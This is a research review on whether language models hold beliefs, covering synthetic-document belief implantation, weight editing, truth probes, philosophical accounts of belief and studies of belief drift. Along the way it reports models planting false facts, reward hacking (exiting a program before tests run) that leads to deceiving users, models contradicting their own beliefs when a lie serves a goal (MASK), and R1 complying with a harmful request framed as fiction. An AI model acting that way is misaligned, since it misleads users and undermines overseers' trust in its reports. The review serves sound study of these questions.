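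The comparison is still somewhat unfair to weight edits, which are designed for single facts, because most of the implanted claims were narratives with several parts. In these experiments, short sentences left out the context needed to connect the parts, while long ones distorted the edit because the subject's key also reflects the words before it. The poor results show that AlphaEdit struggles with complex claims, but a well-chosen edit to a single fact could implant it more deeply. The earlier results on ripple effects and multi-hop questions are better evidence that edits to single facts are often shallow too.

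### Believing or playing along

All the behavioral tests face the objection that a model might act as if a claim were true without believing it. In one informal experiment, a researcher instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. The model scored 100% on all four main measures from the 2025 work by Wang and his co-authors. It also scored at or near 100% when further instructions told it to doubt the claim. Since a model that is only pretending can score this high, a high score on these measures can't establish belief.

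Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the model told to pretend did well on direct questions but much worse once they told it to scrutinize its reasoning. Finetuned models mostly kept making the same claims. The two results conflict, perhaps because the instructions to pretend and to doubt were worded differently in the two tests. When those instructions compete, the one a model follows may be weak evidence of what it believes.

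In a better test, the researchers gave the model a reason to stop pretending by writing scenarios in which answering as if the false claim were true would cause real harm. For subtle claims and for events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave up the claim far more often than the finetuned model did. This is their best behavioral evidence that finetuning does more than teach a role. But harm doesn't always end a role-play. In another informal test, DeepSeek's R1 went along with a harmful request even though it described the situation as fictional in its written reasoning.

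The researchers also trained a model on conversations that began by stating that the claim was false and instructing the model to act as though it were true. When they removed these instructions after training, the model no longer endorsed the claim. The contrast with ordinary synthetic documents suggests that the effects of role-play training can stay confined to the role, while the documents had changed the model's usual answers.

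Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment makes the distinction harder to draw. They trained one model on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document in a special part of the prompt, and then tested the model on new claims. For example, they told the model in this part of the prompt that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that accounted for climate and altitude. This test resembles the one in which a model gives directions to a relocated French capital, except that here the false claim comes from the prompt.

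A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model did nearly as well as copies trained on the specific claim, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse when a user pushed back.

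Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on several tests. But the model may just have learned to stop mentioning where the claims came from. They acknowledge this problem, so they also looked inside the model with the Jacobian lens. Words for falsehood were rare there too, which is some evidence that the model was not silently rejecting the claims.

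*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanting a claim doesn't remove the basic problem of measuring belief. Researchers still have to use much the same methods to test whether a model believes the claim, and the model might be playing a role or believe the claim only in some contexts. This seems right, but implantation has one practical advantage, which is that researchers know which claim they added and can compare the model before and after.

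### Effects on other beliefs

A person who came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F would also change some related beliefs, such as those about oven safety, but not unrelated ones. In informal probing experiments, a researcher tested whether implanted claims have the same effect in Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters. The researcher trained the models on documents supporting the cake claim and two other false claims, then used a truth probe to estimate the probability the models assigned to various statements.

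In the smaller model, the probability of the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and the average probability of 20 related statements that the claim should make more likely rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger model, the probability of the claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for the related statements hardly changed (0.47 to 0.45). Another claim, that the results of arithmetic vary from place to place, did make related statements more probable in both models. The smaller model's ratings of unrelated statements also changed more, so some of the apparent effect on related statements in that model may come from a general disturbance to its ratings.

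Training on falsehoods also weakened the distinction between true and false statements more generally. Before training, the larger model's average probability was 0.88 higher for plainly true statements than for plainly false ones. This gap shrank to 0.78 after training on the cake documents and to 0.67 after training on the arithmetic ones. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap about the same. But training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject matter could account for some of the effect.

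Sutradhar and Roger found a related kind of damage when they asked models whether things were real or fictional. The questions covered real things, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up. Copies trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained to accept claims from its prompt kept most of this ability. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed in either case, so such tests can miss this side effect.

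### Direct answers and later behavior

Implanted claims don't always change what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on them changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behavior on downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political opinions did change behavior on one downstream task, which measured gender bias.

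This study and the smart-oven study tested different things, so their results may not conflict. Code for baking a cake needs a temperature, so a model that accepts the false one has an obvious place to use it. Facts about factory farming give a model reason to change its behavior only if it also has certain values, such as concern for animals, and the documents may not have changed its values.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to earn a reward, for instance by making a program exit before any tests can run. Learning to do this can lead to emergent misalignment, including deceiving users. Telling the model during training that exploiting such flaws is acceptable in this case largely prevents the wider misalignment.

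Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model expressed this view much more often than before, used it in related tasks and defended it in debate, so it passed behavioral tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*. They then trained it on coding problems that it could solve only by cheating. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. If the documents had given the model the same understanding as an explicit instruction, they should have lowered these scores.

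A second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. After learning to cheat, the model cited consequences much more often when explaining its ethical judgments. Jose and Stastny suggest that it is fairly easy to add a new association with synthetic documents but hard to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one training environment, and whether cheating is acceptable is partly a question of values. But the cake advice also has to override something the model learned from many texts, and nobody appears to have tested how it would affect later training.

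## When a stored fact counts as a belief

Belief depth measures how closely an implanted claim resembles a fact learned in ordinary training, but it can't show that either of them is a belief. A model might use the capital of France in hundreds of different answers and still not believe that Paris is the capital, if believing takes more than use. The argument that it does believe this has four premises:

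1. Some state of the model carries the information that Paris is the capital of France.
2. That state affects what the model writes.
3. It does so in many contexts, and in ways that make sense if Paris is the capital.
4. A state that does all this is a belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein take the conditions in the first three premises from older theories of how minds represent the world, and argue that language models meet them. They don't accept the fourth as it stands, because they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act.

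### Carrying information about France

According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that p if, given normal background conditions, p is certain to be true whenever the state occurs. Other philosophers only require the state to make p more likely. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense. These definitions are harder to apply to permanent facts, because Paris is the capital of France whatever state the model is in. A better test is whether the model's state would be different if the fact were different. If France had moved its capital to Lyon two centuries ago, the training text would have named Lyon, and the model would almost certainly have learned to link France's capital to Lyon.

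Some critics doubt that a system trained only on text can have states about France. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but it has never seen anything like the catapult that one of them invents and describes. On this view, "Paris" and "capital" have no more meaning for a language model than "catapult" has for the octopus.

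Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the connection to the world can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model. A barometer reading carries information about a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. They have no firm view on what the octopus could represent, and they point out that many current models also take in images. The reply seems strong for capitals, since most people know the capital of Mongolia only from words and nobody doubts that they have beliefs about it.

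However, an object can carry information without knowing anything. *Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three co-authors, gives the example of animal tracks in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife. The example is consistent with the first premise, which claims only that the information is there, but it shows why the argument needs the other premises, since the tracks don't guide anything that the snow does.

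### Information that the model uses

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use in its answers, so Goldstein and Levinstein support the second premise with evidence from interventions. For example, changing the board state represented inside Othello-GPT changed its moves to match. When Marks and Tegmark intervened on a truth direction in a model, it labeled different statements as true.

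An intervention can still mislead researchers if it produces the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Wang and Veitch's finding that random attention heads worked as well as carefully selected ones is a reason to worry about this. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to establish whether models have states like beliefs, and that researchers should start from behavior. This is a fair criticism of conclusions that rest on one successful intervention. But behavior may not show whether a model has one shared fact or thousands of separately memorized sentences, because both kinds of model can give the same answers.

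### One state behind many answers

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to state that difference precisely. Tacit knowledge lies between two simpler cases. In the first, a system has explicit knowledge, like a database that contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up. In the second, a system merely conforms to a rule. An image classifier that separates cats from dogs conforms to "pointy ears mean cat", but it conforms equally well to "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers alone don't show which rule, if either, it uses.

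A system with tacit knowledge of a fact contains no sentence stating it, but a single internal structure helps to cause all the outputs that depend on it. Davies calls this structure a causal common factor. If a model has one for France's capital, editing it to represent Berlin instead of Paris should change every answer that depends on the capital of France and leave answers about other countries' capitals unchanged. If the model had memorized each answer separately, the same kind of edit would change only one answer.

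Davies himself doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. His account requires all inputs about the same thing to share some property that triggers the same process, but a network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that a transformer gives similar inputs nearby vectors, which may be enough to send them through the same process. As preliminary evidence, Budding cites the editing method ROME, whose edits usually carry over to paraphrases and leave most neighboring facts intact.

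Later tests weaken this evidence. After ROME edits, GPT-J could usually recall the separate facts needed to answer *MQuAKE*'s questions but rarely combined them. Edits also tend to work in only one direction. A critic of the third premise can therefore argue that a model has a loose collection of associations, each tied to a family of wordings, and that paraphrase tests sample only one family. Budding acknowledges that a common factor may be spread over several layers or overlap with others, and that causal tracing may not find it reliably.

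However, a shallow edit doesn't show that the model stored the original fact shallowly. When Anthropic replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, several kinds of answer changed together, as one would expect from the third premise. Goldstein and Levinstein add that making sense of the world comes in degrees, and that some failures may come from complicated, context-sensitive representations rather than a lack of representations.

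They also answer the objection that models only memorize, using the example of a small network trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorized the training examples and did badly on new ones. With more training, it learned a general method and discarded the memorized answers. This example doesn't help much with the capital of France, because no rule predicts which city is a country's capital. Models and people both have to memorize that it is Paris. The third premise depends on how many different answers rely on that one memorized link.

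A model could have tacit knowledge of France's capital without having a belief about it. People, for example, tacitly know rules of grammar that they can't state, partly because they lack the concepts, and they use these rules only to form and understand sentences. A belief about the capital of France involves the concepts of France and of a capital, and it can be used for almost any purpose. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in this fuller sense. But the contrast suggests that a stored fact is closer to a belief the more purposes it serves, so using the fact to give directions or plan a trip is better evidence of belief than repeating it in another paraphrase.

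### Truth, prediction and action

According to the fourth premise, whether a state is a belief depends on what it does. Hofweber and colleagues object that it also depends on what the state is for. A false belief is defective even if it has benefits. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it hasn't. Truth is therefore the standard of correctness for beliefs, but not for every state that represents something.

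Pre-training applies a different standard to a model's states, which is how well they help predict text. If the training text often repeats a popular error, a state that leads the model to repeat it meets this standard. An accurate picture of the world inside the model may help prediction, but a simpler, false picture would be no worse by this standard if it predicted the text equally well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only pre-training generally don't have beliefs.

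They think that further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, training favors internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and being true can become part of the function of those states. Training on text chosen for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect. They admit that raters can only reward answers they believe are true.

The same link from France to Paris might therefore be a belief in a chatbot but not in the pre-trained model that developers built it from, even if the later training did not change that link. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that whether a state is a belief depends on how it works now and not on its history.

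Other skeptics reject the whole argument. Murray Shanahan argues that a basic language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts how sequences continue. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) cites him and replies that this confuses what a system is trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution favored humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because this helped them reproduce. A model may likewise track the truth because this helps it predict the next word of a physics textbook.

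The reply shows that prediction and belief are compatible, but not that any model has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this and treat whether any model does as a largely empirical question. The comparison with evolution also gives some reason to doubt Hofweber and colleagues' argument. If the target of training fixes the standard for a model's states, then reproductive success should fix the standard for human beliefs, and it doesn't. They could answer that evolution selected some human states for accuracy because accuracy helped people survive. But then pre-training might also select some of a model's states for accuracy because accuracy helps the model predict.

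Another objection is that no state is a belief on its own. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. A traveler who wants to reach the capital of France and believes that it is Paris will take the train to Paris. A stored link between France and Paris gives a system no reason to act unless the system also has something like a desire.

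This is why Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world but leave open whether models have beliefs. As evidence for belief, they cite agents that write software, which break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder.

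On the other side, users supply an agent's goals, and most sessions start with no memory of earlier ones. The most serious problem, in their view, is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to attribute any stable goal to the model. They suggest two answers. Each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give different answers because different users want to hear different things.

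### Four standards for a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may have no preference for them. Researchers can, however, inspect and change everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of whether a sentence is true, which the model uses in producing its output. Their standards apply to the representation of "Paris is the capital of France" as true, and not to a stored link between France and Paris, which a model could have without representing the sentence as true.

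| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on matters the model should know about | "Paris is the capital of France" scores high and "Lyon is the capital of France" scores low |
| Coherence | The marks respect logic and don't depend on wording | If the sentence about Paris scores 0.95, its negation scores about 0.05 and "France's capital is Paris" about 0.95 |
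| Uniformity | Researchers can read the marks in the same way for every subject | A probe fitted to statements about animals also works on the sentence about Paris |
| Use | The model relies on the marks in deciding what to write | Changing the mark on the sentence about Paris to "false" leads to worse directions to the capital |

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, not on claims such as "Humans have free will", so these tests, like truth probes, can't separate truth from common belief.

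They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, because a model trained on false text might reasonably believe false things. They rejected this mainly because researchers can test whether a belief is true more easily than whether it is reasonable. The choice matters for the model edited to name Marseille as the capital, which would fail on accuracy for that sentence even though it might hold the new claim as firmly as any other. In the framework, researchers use accuracy on ordinary facts to find the mark of belief, and can then use that mark to look for false beliefs.

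Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein also want their criteria for belief to cover combinations of sentences. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". But many things other than belief are coherent, as the failures of contrast-consistent search showed.

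Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If the same probe works on every subject, researchers can use it where they don't know the truth themselves. A truth direction that pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for plants would not meet this requirement. A model might still track the truth using separate representations for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them for a probe to find.

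Use is the hardest standard to test, because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples, a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain, but recommends a newspaper instead after an intervention marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. The right prediction is less obvious in other cases, because accurate beliefs can lead to false answers. For example, a model with the goal of sending a traveler to the wrong city would still need to represent that the capital of France is Paris.

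### Testing the standards

Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (ACL 2026). They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. The truth directions were consistent across subjects when the probes' training data were diverse. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

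Mendozza and Søgaard think this supports the view that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays roughly the right role. That reading seems reasonable, with two reservations. First, a probe needs diverse training data to find a consistent direction, so the model may have several related marks that the probe combines. Second, the four standards concern a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether beliefs should also stay fairly stable over time but leave the question open, partly because researchers have few ways to measure stability. Truth scores flipped in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, which suggests that this omission matters.

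### Belief as what predicts behavior

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing these to it is the best way to explain and predict what it does. They don't require any particular internal state, so on their view the argument depends almost entirely on its third premise. To apply this view to a language model, researchers need a way to infer its degree of belief from its answers.

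Hofweber and colleagues propose a simple one, based on the probabilities that the model gives to possible replies. For a claim p, they ask "Is it the case that p?" and compute

credence(p) = A / (A + D)

where A is the total probability of all replies that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and D is the total for all replies that disagree. Dividing by A + D removes evasive replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a question about Paris being the capital of France a model gives 0.76 to agreement, 0.04 to disagreement and 0.20 to everything else. Its credence is then 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. The method assumes that the model answers sincerely, and the researchers say that it won't work for a model that can lie.

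Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three domains and asked 16 questions about each case, without treating any single answer as the belief. In one domain, the model read a patient's medical and demographic details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments.

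Three of the 16 questions asked how likely something was, for example that a certain player was the werewolf. The other 13 asked for decisions, some of which were equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one third. The same cutoff applies if missing a werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player, or if the instructions are to act above 33.3%.

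Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability P of "yes" depends on z through

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

where α and β are fixed for each question and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α = 0 and β = 2, for example, a degree of belief of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.5, and a degree of belief of 0.8 gives about 0.94. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the others.

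For the strongest models, the concordance between predicted and actual answers was 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of comparisons in which the predictions put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance.

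Weaker models also decided differently depending on how a choice was framed, often needing a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder think such models may still have degrees of belief but convert them into decisions inconsistently. These framing effects were mostly absent in the strongest models.

This is good evidence for belief as interpretationists understand it. It is weaker evidence for a single state inside the model, because all 16 questions come with the same description of the case. A model could work out each answer separately from the patient's age and medical history, and the answers would still agree. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

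The study also concerns uncertain judgments rather than stored facts. Its method would be hard to apply to the capital of France alone, because a capable model is nearly certain of the answer and there would be no variation to predict. Researchers would need many facts that a model holds with different degrees of confidence, such as the capitals of provinces ranging from well known to obscure.

### Consistency about plain facts

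Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) study plain facts in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Their example is a request for directions to the capital of France. In the benchmark itself, they ask the model for each fact three times and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief.

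Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues find that models trained with more computing power have more correct beliefs when measured in this way. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation* (2026) reports that size alone doesn't make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics does. It uses multiple-choice questions on which any choice is correct, so a model's consistency doesn't depend on picking the right answer. The two findings are compatible because a larger model can answer more factual questions correctly without being any better at staying consistent with an answer it has just given.

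*The MASK Benchmark* also shows why a model's answers can't simply be equated with its beliefs. Ren and colleagues put models in situations where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement for a company. The ten models in their main comparison contradicted their own answers to neutral questions about the same fact in 27% to 63% of cases. Models trained with more computing power weren't more honest. An interpretationist can explain these contradictions by attributing to the model both a belief and a goal that conflicts with stating it, but only if the belief shows up clearly somewhere else.

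### Whose belief it is

"The model believes that Paris is the capital of France" could be about the weights, which are the same in every conversation, or about one conversation, with its own text and activations. It could also be about a persona, the character the model plays. The statement can be true of one of these and false of another, as when a user's claim that France has moved its capital changes the model's answers in that conversation only.

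Philosophers often separate dispositional beliefs, which people have even while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein compare dispositional beliefs to a model's weights and occurrent beliefs to its activations. They use this comparison to answer an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. A deployed model's weights can't change in this way, but its activations can. On Helton's view, then, the stored link to Paris might guide a model's answers without being a belief, while the state it produces in a conversation could be one.

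Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief belongs to a model's weights or to the individual conversation. They had a model write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case without giving a probability. They then started several independent continuations from each piece and asked for a probability in each one. Continuations of the same reasoning would agree much more closely than continuations of different reasoning if the belief belonged to the individual conversation, but no more closely if it belonged entirely to the weights.

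In the two models tested, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, shared reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities given for a single case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. So part of the belief seems to come from the weights and part seems to develop in the conversation. Reasoning can change little about the capital of France, and almost all continuations would presumably give Paris. A stored fact is therefore a better candidate for a belief held in the weights than a suspicion about a player in a game.

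Longer conversations can change a model's opinions considerably. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read at length, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. After reading texts by political authors and figures, Grok 4 had changed 27.2% of its positions on political issues.

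Geng and colleagues also tested behavior by giving the models tasks in which each action implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some sympathy for veganism. The models' actions changed too, but not always by the same amount as their stated positions. After the debates, DeepSeek V3.1 had changed 44.4% of its stated positions but only 23.9% of its actions. If belief is what guides action, some of the changes in stated positions weren't changes of belief.

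These results are weak evidence about stored facts, because the questions concerned moral, safety and political views. The researchers also chose debate topics on which different models often disagree, where a change of position is more likely. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) is closer to the case of France. It pairs expressions of belief with facts about the world and measures how far 16 models follow what the prompt suggests. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did so less than smaller models and those that were only pre-trained. Answers about plain facts therefore seem to depend more on the weights, and less on the prompt, in better models.

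In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, a prompt describing a character barely changed a model's truth scores, while intensive training in character changed them more. A persona that exists only in a prompt therefore seems to rely mostly on the model's beliefs, though one trained into the weights may come to have some of its own.
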